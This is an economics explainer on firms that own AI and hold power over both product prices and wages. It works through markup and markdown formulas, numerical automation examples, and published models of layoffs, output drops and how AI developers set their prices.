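# When AI owners are both the sellers of goods and the buyers of labor

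## How one firm can have power over both prices and wages

A firm has market power when it can choose its prices instead of accepting whatever the market offers. A seller with few rivals, for example, can charge more than its product costs to make. Some employers also have market power and can pay workers less than the workers bring in while still keeping most of them. A company that controls artificial intelligence (AI) may hold both kinds of power. Unlike ordinary employers, it may also be able to make the product without the workers whose pay it sets.

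Economists have modeled firms with power over both prices and wages, and have measured the two together in a few industries. Nobody has yet measured both together for AI. Much of the analysis therefore rests on theory developed for other purposes.

### Monopoly power and monopsony power

Monopoly power is a seller's ability to set its price above its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) without losing all its customers. A firm can have this power without being the only seller. It is usually measured by the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost. A firm that charges 80 for a product with a marginal cost of 60 has a markup of 1.33. The markup that maximizes profit depends on the demand elasticity, ε, which is the percentage fall in the firm's sales when it raises its price by one percent. *Markups and Markdowns* (Syverson, 2024) derives this markup as ε/(ε − 1). It is 1.33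 when the elasticity is 4 but only 1.11 when the elasticity is 10, because a firm whose customers leave easily has to keep its price close to marginal cost.

Monopsony power, the counterpart on the hiring side, is an employer's ability to cut pay without losing all its workers. If employers competed perfectly for workers, pay would rise to the marginal revenue product of labor, the extra revenue a firm gets from one more worker, because any firm that paid less would lose its staff to a rival. The markdown is the percentage by which the wage falls short of this extra revenue. If a worker adds 60 to revenue and earns 40, the markdown is 33 percent.

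The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony" to economics in 1933, in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition*. She credited the word to B. L. Hallward, a classicist at the university (Thornton 2004, *Retrospectives*). The Greek means roughly "single buyer", which has encouraged people to picture a mining town with one mine. Some competition authorities still use the term in roughly that sense. In *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels*, a background note for the OECD, May and Lee (2022) reserve it for one powerful buyer, or a small number of them, facing many sellers, though they acknowledge that labor economists use it more broadly.

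Labor economists now mostly define monopsony power without counting employers. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu 2026), a survey of the field, defines it by the labor supply elasticity to the firm, η, which is the percentage change in a firm's workforce when that firm alone changes its wage by one percent. If η is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its workers. Under perfect competition, η would be infinite and the firm would lose all of them. A low η means strong monopsony power, and most estimates lie between 1 and 4.

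This is closer to Robinson's own analysis than the etymology suggests. In the book's chapter *Monopsonistic Exploitation of Labour* (1969 edition), Robinson traced low pay to a supply of labor "imperfectly elastic to the unit of control", where the unit of control is whoever decides on the hiring. The supply is imperfectly elastic because a firm that wants more people may have to attract them from better-paid occupations, cover the cost of a move from a distant region, or overcome a preference for other work.

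Modern models add to that list. Workers may have few employers to choose from. In the simplest model of such a market, a firm's η equals the market's labor supply elasticity divided by the firm's share of employment, so a firm with a quarter of the jobs in a market with an elasticity of 0.5 has an η of 2. Workers also hear about only some of the openings elsewhere, and they care about a job's commute, hours and coworkers. Caldwell and colleagues think these differences between jobs are probably the main source of employers' power. If so, an AI owner can still have considerable power over wages when there are many other employers around, and a very large employer may have little if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes.

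Economists express the same gap between the wage and the marginal revenue product in different ways. When η = 2, the wage is 33 percent below the marginal revenue product, which is the markdown as defined above, 1/(1 + η). Caldwell and colleagues express the gap as a share of the wage, 1/η, which gives 50 percent. Syverson divides the marginal revenue product by the wage, which gives 1.5.

### The combined wage formula

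*Imperfect Competition and Rents in Labor and Product Markets* (Kroft, Luo and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase "double market power" for a firm that can profitably set its price above marginal cost and its wage below the marginal revenue product of labor. The wage such a firm pays follows from a single decision about whether to hire one more worker.

Take the revenue first. The new worker makes some extra output, the marginal product of labor (MPL). To sell it, the firm has to lower its price a little, and it lowers the price on everything it sells, not only on the new units. Each extra unit therefore adds less to revenue than its price P. It adds P × (1 − 1/ε). The worker's marginal revenue product is then

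MRPL = P × MPL × (1 − 1/ε).

On the cost side there is a similar complication. To attract another worker the firm must offer a slightly higher wage w, and if it pays everyone the same, all existing workers get the raise too. The marginal cost of labor is the new worker's wage plus those raises:

MCL = w × (1 + 1/η).

The firm keeps hiring as long as the first quantity exceeds the second, and stops where they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for the wage gives

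w = P × MPL × (1 − 1/ε) × η/(1 + η).

In 2024 slides of the same title, Kroft, Luo and colleagues derive this result in the same way, but they use the inverses of the two elasticities, θ = 1/η and ϵ = 1/ε.

P × MPL is what customers pay for the last worker's output. The factor (1 − 1/ε) is the share left after the firm allows for the price cut. It would equal 1 if the firm could sell any amount at the going price. The factor η/(1 + η) is the share left after the firm allows for the raises. It would equal 1 if the firm could hire any number of workers at the going wage. Macmillan's *Imperfect Labor Markets*, a textbook summary, uses Robinson's names for the two losses. "Monopolistic exploitation" is the gap between the value of the output and the marginal revenue product, and "monopsonistic exploitation" is the gap between the marginal revenue product and the wage, which comes from power in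 hiring. Robinson, in *Monopolistic Exploitation of Labour* (1969 edition), gave the product-market half its own chapter. That half is less intuitive, because a worker can earn less than the value of their output even where many employers compete for workers, if the firm has to cut its price to sell more.

Because the two factors multiply, they are hard to tell apart from outside the firm. Syverson rearranges the same condition to give the labor share, here the part of a firm's revenue that goes to workers. That share equals the percentage by which output grows when labor grows by one percent, divided by the product of the markup and (1 + 1/η). A researcher who sees only a low labor share therefore cannot tell whether it comes from the firm's power over prices or its power over wages.

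The formula also depends on conditions that real firms often fail to meet. It assumes that the firm maximizes profit, posts one wage, and considers only how many people that wage will attract. Caldwell and colleagues list many other things that employers consider, including minimum wages, staff who slack off when pay is low, and resentment when coworkers earn different amounts. Any of these can keep a firm from using the monopsony power that η measures, and the markdown reflects only the power it uses. For example, a firm with an η of 2 may pay the full marginal revenue product because of a binding minimum wage, but it could cut pay as soon as that minimum was removed.

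### The same firm with and without competition

Suppose that, before there is any AI, one firm faces the demand curve P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units it sells. It also faces the labor supply curve w = 20 + L, where w is the wage and L is the number of workers. Each worker makes one unit, so Q = L, and wages are the firm's only cost.

With full competition in both markets, the wage rises until it equals the price. That happens where 100 − L = 20 + L, at 40 workers, with a wage and a price of 60.

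If the firm has power over its price only, it takes into account that selling more lowers the price, but it treats the wage as given, as it would if rival employers were ready to hire its workers away. (The going wage still moves along 20 + L as total employment changes.) The extra revenue from another worker is 100 − 2L, and the firm hires until 100 − 2L = 20 + L, which gives 26.7 workers, a wage of 46.7 and a price of 73.3. If the firm has power over wages only, it takes the price as given but takes into account that hiring more raises the wage, so the condition becomes 100 − L = 20 + 2L. This gives the same result because the two curves in this example are equally steep. If one were steeper than the other, the two cases would give different results.

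With power in both markets, the firm hires until 100 − 2L = 20 + 2L. That gives 20 workers, a wage of 40 and a price of 80.

| Competition | Workers | Wage | Price | Profit | Wages as share of revenue | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, in both markets | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Power over the price only | 26.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 711 | 64% | 178 |
| Power over the wage only | 26.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 711 | 64% | 178 |
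| Power over both | 20 | 40 | 80 | 800 | 50% | 400 |

(Deadweight loss is the value that disappears altogether, because the firm leaves out workers whose output customers value at more than the workers would accept in pay.)

The firm would stop at 20 workers. Hiring a 21st would raise the wage to 41, so the firm would pay 41 to the new worker and 1 more to each of the other 20, or 61 in all. The price would fall to 79, and revenue would rise by only 59, from 1,600 to 1,659. The firm would lose 2 on the hire, even though customers would pay 79 for what the worker makes and the worker would accept 41.

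The formula gives the same wage. At a price of 80 and sales of 20, the demand elasticity is 4, so the first factor is 3/4. At a wage of 40 with 20 workers, the labor supply elasticity is 2, so the second factor is 2/3. The wage is therefore 80 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40, which is half the value of the worker's output. Of the other 40, 20 is the gap between the value of the output (80) and the marginal revenue product (60), and 20 is the gap between the marginal revenue product and the wage.

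The worker gets half the value of the output, which is two-thirds of the competitive wage (40 instead of 60). The fractions differ because the formula uses the firm's own price, which the firm has already raised, and the markdown compares pay with what the worker brings in at this firm, not with what a competitive market would have paid.

Power over wages alone also raises the price customers pay, from 60 to 73.3, because the firm lowers wages by hiring fewer workers and so produces less. Power over the purchase of goods can have the same effect. May and Lee cite an estimate that a buyers' cartel in American meatpacking in the early twentieth century raised consumer prices and lowered volumes, though farmers lost much more than consumers did. Prices rise only if the firm also has some influence over the product market. A factory that hires locally but sells worldwide can depress wages in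 its town without changing the world price.

The second kind of power does less additional harm than the first. The first lowers the wage by 13.3 and the second lowers it by another 6.7. Employment falls and the price rises by the same amounts. Kroft and colleagues prove a more general version of this in their model. A firm that gains power over wages has a reason to cut employment. But if it also faces a downward-sloping demand curve, its price rises as its output shrinks, which makes each remaining worker more valuable to it, so it cuts less.

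In the example, the first kind of power adds 178 to deadweight loss, and the second adds another 222. The loss per job grows as employment falls. The 40th worker made something worth 60 and wanted 60 to make it, but once employment is down to 26.7, the next worker to go makes something worth 73.3 and would accept 46.7. Going from one kind of power to both raises the firm's profit by 89, while its workers and its customers each lose 156.

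### Monopsony power and bargaining power

An employer with monopsony power lowers pay by hiring fewer people, while an employer with bargaining power, the upper hand in pay talks, can lower pay without cutting hiring. Everyday speech treats the two as the same, and May and Lee note that even competition specialists sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

A variant of the example illustrates this. The firm can sell any amount at a fixed price of 60, and workers have different outside options, meaning what they would get without an agreement, such as another job or time at home. These options rise from 20, so the labor supply curve is again w = 20 + L. A firm that posts a single wage hires 20 workers at 40 each. If the firm instead knows every worker's outside option, deals with each one separately and has all the bargaining power, it hires all 40 workers whose options are below 60 and pays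 each just enough to accept. Wages then run from 20 to 60 and average 40, the same as the posted wage, but employment is twice as high.

The workers are still worse off. Under the posted wage they shared rents of 200, rent being income above what it took to bring them into the job. They get none when the firm negotiates with each worker separately and has all the bargaining power. If the two sides split the gains evenly, the firm still hires 40 people and average pay rises to 50. Caldwell and colleagues make the general point that when firms negotiate worker by worker, η no longer determines the gap between pay and productivity, and monopsony need not destroy any jobs.

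Robinson, in *Exploitation*, accepted that bargaining strength matters but held that the fundamental cause of exploitation is the lack of perfect elasticity in the supply of labor or in the demand for the product. *Unit 6 The firm and its employees*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, distinguishes an employer's ability to pay less by hiring fewer people from its ability to make people work hard by threatening to dismiss them.

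AI could change any or all of these. It affects bargaining most directly through the firm's outside option. A firm that can hand a task to an AI system loses less when talks with a worker break down, so it can hold out for a lower wage even if η is unchanged. AI's effect on the posted wage is separate and depends on what the AI costs per unit.

### Three positions an AI owner can occupy

"AI company" covers businesses that stand in quite different relations to the workers whom AI might replace. Take call handlers at an insurance company.

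A software firm that builds a call-answering system and sells access to it is an AI developer. It may have monopoly power over the insurers that buy from it. It has no monopsony power over the insurers' call handlers, because it does not employ them: there is no wage that it could cut and no workforce that it would lose by cutting it. Its product can still depress their pay, by giving insurers a cheaper way to answer the phone, and the price it charges for access affects how far that goes. But this is competition from a substitute, and the wage formula does not describe it. (The developer may well have monopsony power over its own engineers, who are different people.)

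The insurer is an AI-using firm that hires call handlers and sells policies, so it can have power over both wages and prices, and the formula applies to it in full. This is true whether it built the AI or bought it, although that choice affects what the AI costs.

Some companies both use their own AI and sell it to others. An insurer might build a system, run it alongside its own call handlers and sell access to competitors. It can substitute the system for its own staff and pay only the running cost. It doesn't employ the call handlers at other insurers and only supplies the system to the companies that do.

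Only the AI-using firm and the company that does both can hold monopsony power over the workers concerned. When a developer with monopoly power sells to an insurer with monopoly power, policyholders pay both companies' markups, which economists call double marginalization. Kroft and colleagues point out that double market power is similar but occurs within a single firm, which takes one margin from its customers and another from its workers.

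## Models of a single firm that owns the AI, hires the workers and sells the output

Economists have built few models of a firm like the insurer that runs its own call-answering system. The worked example becomes such a model if the firm also owns an AI system that can make any number of units at a cost of 50 each.

### Why a firm replaces people who earn 40 with AI that costs 50

Before AI, the firm employed 20 people at a wage of 40 and sold their output at 80 a unit. Replacing a worker with AI that costs 50 a unit is profitable, even though the wage is only 40, because the firm pays everyone the same wage and can lower it by 1 each time it cuts a worker. Its wage bill is 800 with 20 workers at 40 and 741 with 19 at 39, so dismissing one worker saves 59, and the AI makes that worker's unit for 50.

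The firm therefore compares the cost of AI with the marginal cost of labor, which in the example is 20 + 2L, or 60 when L is 20. The dismissal saves 59 rather than 60 only because the firm can't dismiss a fraction of a worker. The firm keeps replacing workers until the marginal cost of labor falls to 50, the cost of AI. It then employs 15 workers at a wage of 35, and dismissing one more would save only 49.

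The firm now decides separately how much to sell. It raises output until the extra revenue from another unit, 100 − 2Q, has fallen to 50, which happens at 25 units and a price of 75. People make 15 units and the AI makes 10. Profit rises from 800 to 850, and wages fall from 50 to 28 percent of revenue.

With full competition, any seller can use the AI at 50 and any employer can bid for the workers. The price and the wage then both fall from 60 to 50, output rises from 40 to 50, and 30 people keep their jobs.

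| Competition, with AI at 50 | Workers | Units made by AI | Output | Wage | Price | Profit | Units an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, in both markets | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Power over the price only | 26.7 | 0 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 711 | 0.64 |
| Power over the wage only | 15 | 35 | 50 | 35 | 50 | 225 | 0.70 |
| Power over both | 15 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 75 | 850 | 0.47 |

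(The last column takes each worker to work one hour.)

A firm with power over only its price does not use this AI, which costs 50. It produces so little that it can hire all the workers it needs at a wage of 46.7, and it has no reason to count the raises that hiring more workers would require. Power over the wage makes the AI attractive, because the firm then counts those raises as part of the cost of labor.

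When the firm does use AI, the wage no longer depends on the firm's power over the price. The wage is 35 in both of the last two rows, although the price is 50 in one and 75 in the other. Once AI supplies the last unit at a constant cost of 50, that cost replaces the worker's marginal revenue product in setting the wage. The wage is then 50 × η/(1 + η), where η is 2.33 at this point on the supply curve, and the price is 50 × ε/(ε − 1), where ε is 3. Ending the firm's power over the price would lower the price to 50 but leave the 15 workers' money wage at 35.

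At the firm with both powers, an hour's pay bought half a unit of the product before AI and buys 0.47 units with it. Under full competition, it buys one unit both before and after, because the wage and the price fall together. The gap widens as AI gets cheaper. When AI costs just above 20 and the last workers are about to lose their jobs, an hour's pay still buys one unit under competition but only a third of a unit from the firm with both powers. However, workers spend most of their money on other things, and relative to the price of those, wages fall more under competition. The competitive wage falls by 17 percent, from 60 to 50, while the wage at the firm with both powers falls by 12.5 percent from an already low level.

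In the example, AI raises the combined gains of workers, customers and the firm by 75 when the firm has power in both markets and by 100 under competition, so deadweight loss grows from 400 to 425. Of this, 312.5 comes from units the firm does not make, though customers would pay more than 50 for them. The other 112.5 comes from using AI, at a cost of 50, for work that people would have done for between 35 and 50.

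These results all depend on the firm posting a single wage for all workers. If it could pay each worker only their outside option, it would keep its 20 workers, hire about seven more, and leave the AI unused.

### A sole employer whose output falls as its profit rises

Output in the worked example can only rise when AI arrives, because the firm can have as much AI as it wants at 50. Barkan (2024) reached the opposite result in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, which models a firm that is the only seller and employer in its economy.

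The firm can produce in two ways. The old technology needs both workers and capital (machines, including computers), and makes A_old × K^0.5 × L^0.5 units of output from K units of capital and L units of labor. The automation technology needs only capital, and makes A_auto × K units. The economy has a fixed stock of 50 units of capital, so giving more machines to automation leaves fewer for workers. Barkan considers a fixed stock reasonable if the technology changes much faster than people can build machines.

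Households decide how much to work by weighing consumption against leisure, and below a wage of 2 they do not work at all. This floor is not a legal minimum wage. It reflects what people's time is worth to them, or the least they can live on. Above it, the wage needed to attract L units of labor is

w = 2/(1 − L/250).

Barkan raises A_auto from zero to represent improving AI and solves for the firm's best choice at each level. The firm does not automate until a machine can make more on its own than the last machine adds alongside the workers, which happens at A_auto = 1 under the chosen parameters. Employment then drops from about 20 units to zero by the time A_auto reaches roughly 1.2. Output falls by about 40 percent, but profit rises because the lost output is worth less than the wages saved.

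Barkan worries about the abruptness, because AI could become quite advanced with no visible effect on the economy and then transform it after a small further advance. Output recovers as A_auto keeps rising. With 50 machines and no workers, output is 50 × A_auto, so it returns to its old level of 100 when A_auto reaches 2. Barkan also worries that before then, people without wages may starve, and a financial crisis could halt the research that was supposed to bring the recovery. With some other parameter values, output never falls.

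### The same economy with competition

Barkan presents the lack of competition as the model's key distinguishing feature, and contrasts the model with competitive ones in which better technology raises output. The 2024 paper does not solve its equations for a competitive economy, but this is easy to do by setting the wage equal to labor's marginal product, as it would be if many firms bid for workers, and keeping everything else the same. The figures in the following table are new calculations made this way and do not come from the paper.

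| Automation productivity (A_auto) | Output, sole employer | Labor, sole employer | Output, competition | Labor, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100 | 21.0 | 108 | 24.3 |
| 1.1 | 76 | 9.8 | 97 | 19.2 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

(The paper gives A_old as about 3.01, but its stated condition, that an extra machine adds exactly 1 unit before AI, yields 3.09, which the table uses. With 3.01, competitive output before AI would be 103 and would still drop to 60.)

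Output also falls under competition, by about 44 percent, slightly more than under a single firm. The fall starts later under competition, at an A_auto of about 1.08 instead of 1, and more people stay employed along the way. But labor disappears at an A_auto of about 1.19 in both economies.

The reason is that workers add less as automation improves and machines can make more on their own. With A_auto at 1, each worker uses about 2.4 machines and makes about 4.8 units with them. The same machines running alone would make 2.4, so the worker adds the other 2.4. Once A_auto passes 1.19, a worker adds less than 2, and nobody will work for less than 2. No employer can then profitably hire anyone, however strong the competition for workers. When the last workers leave, their machines make half as much as before.

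This result requires both the fixed capital and the wage floor. If 24.3 units of labor stayed at work whatever the wage, competitive output would never fall, and would be slightly above 108 when A_auto is 1.2. If the firm could buy more machines at a constant price, it could automate without taking any from its workers, much as the firm in the worked example does.

In a follow-up post, *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive*, Barkan (2025) found the same result in a competitive model. Output falls over a middle range of automation productivity and recovers once machines have replaced all labor. As automation improves over that range, the return to capital rises while wages and employment fall. So the 2024 result comes from scarce capital and from people who can afford, or are forced, to stop working, while the owner's market power affects the timing.

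The parameters also give the employer much less power over wages than "sole employer" suggests. At the starting point, the elasticity of labor supply is about 11, compared with 1 to 4 for most ordinary firms, so the wage is only 8 percent below labor's marginal product. An economy's only employer should face an even lower elasticity than ordinary firms do, since its workers have no other employer to go to. *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure* (Azar and Vives, 2021) cites a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity of total hours worked with respect to wages at about 0.59. If labor supply responded that little to wages, far more people would keep working at lower pay, and output would fall less or not at all.

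The model also leaves unclear how much the displaced workers lose. In the version that produces this supply curve, the floor of 2 implies that households have the equivalent of 1,000 units of consumption from some other source, ten times everything the firm makes, so they give up their jobs with little regret. Barkan also describes a harsher version, in which households that earn too little to subsist starve, and reports nearly the same path for output and profit. Whether the transition is an inconvenience or a catastrophe therefore depends on which version applies, and this can't be determined from the output figures.

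### One good leaves only one kind of power

The firm in Barkan's model is also nominally a monopolist, but its monopoly has no effect. The good is the unit of account, so its price is always 1, and the firm's profit is its output minus what it pays for labor and capital, measured in units of the good. Because producing more never lowers the price, the factor for the product market in the combined wage formula equals 1.

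Adding a separate demand curve would not fix this, because in an economy with one good, the only price that matters to workers is how much of the good an hour's work buys. Raising the price of the good is therefore the same as cutting the wage. Azar and Vives prove a version of this in a model of an economy with a few large firms. With a single good, the gap between the real wage and labor's marginal product depends on how few firms hire and how responsive labor supply is, and power over the product price does not widen it. More concentration still lowers employment, real wages and the labor share, as long as larger scale does not make firms more productive.

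A firm that can move prices will choose differently depending on whether it maximizes profit counted in goods or in hours of labor. In Barkan's economy before AI, leaving aside the charge for capital, the firm hires about 21 units of labor if it counts profit in goods and about 18 if it counts profit in labor. Azar and Vives avoid choosing a unit by having managers maximize the well-being of the shareholders. If the shareholders do no paid work and want only the good, this amounts to maximizing profit counted in goods, so Barkan's use of that unit is defensible for such owners.

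When there are several goods, a firm's power over prices is again separate from its power over wages. A firm that hires more people and makes more raises the real wage and also lowers the price of its own product relative to other goods. Azar and Vives find that concentration in product markets does widen the pay gap in this setting. The worked example also fits this setting, since its customers pay with money earned elsewhere. A one-good model such as Barkan's can show the effects of an employer's power over wages but not how that power combines with power over prices.

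### Firms that ignore the spending their layoffs destroy

The demand curve in the worked example stays at P = 100 − Q however many people the firm dismisses, so it leaves out the fact that workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) builds its model around this fact, and in that model a single firm does better than many firms do.

A number of identical firms, N, sell the same product. Each has a fixed set of tasks, one per worker, and chooses what share to hand to AI. A task yields one unit of output whoever does it. Automating it saves the firm the wage w minus the cost of AI, c, but each further task is harder to integrate than the one before. Wages stay fixed in the basic version. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the product, and owners spend nothing on it. A dismissed worker gets back a share ρ of the lost income from a new job or from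 transfers. (The paper calls this share η, which here stands for the labor supply elasticity.) Each automated task therefore removes

ℓ = λ(1 − ρ)w

from spending on the product.

The firms share that spending equally. A firm that dismisses a worker keeps the whole saving of w − c but loses only ℓ/N in sales, while its rivals lose the rest. It automates until the cost of integrating the next task equals w − c − ℓ/N. If the firms maximized their joint profit, they would count the full loss ℓ and stop automating earlier.

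Automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, even when every firm knows exactly how much spending the layoffs will destroy. A firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it also forgoes the savings from automating.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the wage is 100, the AI cost is 30, workers spend half their income on the product, and 30 percent of lost income is replaced. These are the paper's illustrative values, scaled up, and they make ℓ equal to 35. Suppose also that the cost of integrating a task rises steadily from zero for the first task to 100 for the last.

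| Firms | Tasks automated | Workers' income per original worker (100 before AI) | Firms' profit gain per original worker | Corrective tax per automated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 75.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 63 | 4.6 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 54.5 | 1.6 | 30 |
| Very many | 70% | 51 | 0 | 35 |

All columns except the last show outcomes without the tax. With very many firms, automation runs at twice the rate that would maximize joint profit, and the lost sales cancel out all the firms' savings. Workers and owners both end up worse off than if the firms had automated less.

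The corrective tax on each automated task is ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the spending lost when the task is automated and N is the number of firms. Each firm already bears ℓ/N of that loss, and the tax equals the rest, which falls on other firms. If ℓ is 35 and there are seven firms, the tax is 30. With one firm the tax is zero, because the sole seller bears the whole loss and already weighs it against the wage it saves.

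The single firm still automates 35 percent of the tasks, and its workers' income falls by almost a quarter. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas deliberately judge outcomes by the firms' joint profit, to show that even a planner who gives workers no weight would have reason to intervene. A planner who does give them weight would want less automation than the single firm chooses.

### Which policies reach the decision to automate

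Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also test other common proposals in their model. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, adds a fixed sum to demand. It raises living standards and profits, but automating one more task still saves and costs a firm as much as before, so the firm automates just as many tasks. It could even make matters slightly worse, since higher profits attract more firms and each firm then bears a smaller part of the damage. A proportional tax on profits also leaves automation unchanged, because the choice that gives the highest profit before the tax also gives the highest profit after it.

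Retraining works better because it reduces ℓ itself, by raising the share of lost income that people recover. If dismissed workers found jobs that paid more than their old ones, ℓ would turn negative, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. According to the paper, this is unlikely for now, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

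Giving workers a share of profits restores only a little of the lost spending. In the example with seven firms, giving them all of the profits would lower automation only from 65 percent to about 61 percent, since workers spend half of that money elsewhere. No firm would choose to share its profits, because only a small fraction of each dollar it gave up would return to it as sales.

Agreements among firms target the right decision, but they have to include every firm. If four of the seven firms chose their automation jointly, they would take into account four-sevenths of the lost spending and automate half of their tasks, still well above 35 percent. Each member would also gain by breaking the agreement.

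Of the six instruments, only the automation tax removes the distortion completely. Its revenue could also pay for retraining, which would lower the tax needed later. But the authorities would have to observe how much each firm automates, and a country that acted alone could drive the work abroad. If AI also produces more per task than a person does, a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) is too low, because each firm then automates partly to take market share from rivals that are doing the same.

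The ranking of policies reverses if AI becomes so cheap that automating everything maximizes joint profit. The automation tax then has nothing to correct, and the remaining problem is how to distribute income. In that case Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

How far this applies to a real economy depends on where the lost spending goes. The wages that firms stop paying become profits, which owners spend or save. If owners save them, interest rates should fall until somebody else borrows and spends the money. In that case total demand holds up and the usual argument for a corrective tax disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy without frictions. But they argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero or when dismissed workers cannot borrow against future earnings, and that makers of mass-market goods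 will suffer in any case because rich owners buy other things. They do not derive these claims from their model, which has no interest rate.

There is also no direct evidence yet. The paper points to layoffs, including about 55,000 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in 2025, out of more than a million announced. But layoffs alone are consistent with almost any account of automation. Stronger evidence would be falling profits across an industry of many small firms that are all using capable AI to cut staff, and the paper acknowledges that displacement has not reached the scale needed to see that.

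### When concentration harms and when it helps

The two models disagree about concentration because of what each leaves out. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm cannot produce less to raise its price, because its output always equals its number of tasks, and it cannot lower wages by hiring fewer people. Even where the paper lets wages vary, firms take the going wage as given, and a footnote sets aside the monopsony that would arise if they used their joint power over wages. A merger can therefore only make the merged firm take into account more of the spending it destroys. In the worked example, a merger can only work in the opposite direction, by raising the price, lowering the wage, and using AI in place of people who would have worked for less than the AI costs. A real merger between large AI-using firms would have some of both effects, and no study has estimated which would be larger.

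The helpful effect would probably often be small, because the single firm in *The AI Layoff Trap* receives all of the spending at stake. An insurer with no rivals would lose only what its former call handlers had spent on its policies, a tiny part of their budgets. Other businesses would bear the loss when those workers cut their spending on rent, groceries and cars. An ordinary monopolist would therefore have little of the self-restraint that the model predicts, but it would still have full power over its own prices and staff.

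Azar and Vives study firms whose managers act on behalf of investors with shares in many industries, such as index funds. These managers consider that hiring more people raises demand for other industries' products, which can lead their firms to employ more. This happens when labor supply responds strongly to wages and customers do not easily switch between industries' products. Shared ownership of rivals within one industry, by contrast, always reduces employment and pay. An investor who owned the leading AI-using firm in each of many industries would therefore have more reason to limit job cuts than one who owned all the insurers.

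Concentration can also protect some workers when the owner of the AI sells it instead of using it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a single AI producer that hires engineers and replaceable workers, such as coders who test and train the system, and sells the AI to competing firms that make everything else. The producer has power over both the price of AI and the wages it pays. As long as those firms use both AI and replaceable workers, the two must cost the same, so the workers' wage equals the price of AI. The producer keeps that price high by making less AI than competing producers would, and it hires some replaceable workers itself partly because this raises demand for the AI. As a result, displacement is slower and replaceable workers earn more than they would if producers competed, but engineers earn less and the economy produces less in total.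 In the worked example, by contrast, the owner uses its own AI at a running cost of 50 and pays the remaining workers 35.

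## Models of an AI company that sells a substitute for workers to other firms

When a developer sells AI to other firms, a high price slows the replacement of workers, which could protect them. It also makes goods more expensive and sends money to the developer, which could hurt workers further. Economists have published models that support each conclusion.

The worked example supports the first. Suppose many firms compete to hire workers and sell output, with demand still P = 100 − Q and labor supply still w = 20 + L. A single developer sells these firms an AI that costs the developer 50 a unit to run. As long as the firms use both people and AI, competition keeps the wage, the price of AI and the price of the product equal. If the developer charges p, customers buy 100 − p units, p − 20 people work, and the AI makes the other 120 − 2p units. The developer's profit, (p − 50)(120 − 2p), is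 highest at a price of 55.

| | Wage and product price | Workers | Units made by AI | Workers' rents | Customers' gains | Developer's profit | Total gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 40 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 1,600 |
| AI sold at 55 | 55 | 35 | 10 | 612.5 | 1,012.5 | 50 | 1,675 |
| AI sold at its cost of 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 450 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,700 |

(Customers' gains are what they would have been willing to pay, minus what they did pay.)

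Because the developer can set its price, the wage falls half as much as it would if AI were sold at cost. Compared with that case, customers lose 237.5, of which 162.5 goes to workers, 50 goes to the developer, and 25 goes to no one.

### The Lerner rule for AI prices

The developer's price follows the Lerner rule, named after the economist Abba Lerner:

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε,

where MC is marginal cost. This is another way of writing the markup ε/(ε − 1). In the example, the developer keeps 5 of every 55 it charges, or 1/11, because the demand elasticity for its AI is 11 at that price. The elasticity is high because a dearer AI loses sales in two ways: customers buy less of the product, and firms hire people back.

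OpenAI and Anthropic say that they pursue the good of humanity as well as profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what a developer with such aims should charge. Their developer has a monopoly over an AI that performs some skill exactly as people do, and it sells to competing firms. Its best price follows a modified rule,

(P − MC)/P = M/ε, with M = 1 − μ + μD + νS.

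(The paper writes ν as λ, which stood for something else in the previous section.)

The 1 represents profit. A developer that cares only about profit has an M of 1 and charges the ordinary monopoly price. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the developer cares about the well-being of everyone except its investors. Subtracting μ lowers the price, because a price above cost excludes buyers who would pay more than the AI costs to run.

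D represents distribution. It adds up the hours that households work in the affected skill, relative to the amount of AI sold, and counts poorer households' hours as positive and richer households' as negative. If the AI competes mainly with poor households, D is positive and the price rises. S, which is always positive, represents stable wages, and ν is the weight the developer puts on them. S also adds up the affected hours, but divides each household's hours by its former earnings, so a $10,000 loss counts for more when a low-paid worker bears it.

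D and S both shrink as the AI spreads. When AI already does most of the work in an occupation, using one percent more of it brings large savings, but the remaining workers' wages fall by at most a fraction of a percent.

### What the rule implies for 525 occupations

Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations. For each, they imagine an AI that does the work at half the current cost of labor. Workers leave the affected occupation at 4 percent a year, so half are gone after about 17 years. Depending on its aims, the developer would give up $1 of profit either to benefit the economy by $2 or to raise the wages of an average displaced worker by $2.

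| What the developer values | Price above marginal cost at launch | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total gains | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, total gains and distribution | 15% for AI that replaces low-paid work, 14% for high-paid work | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above 32%, most of all for low-paid work | 50% |
| All of these | 33% for low-paid work, 15% for high-paid work | 20% |

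The profit-maximizing price rises over time because fewer people remain in the occupation to compete with the AI.

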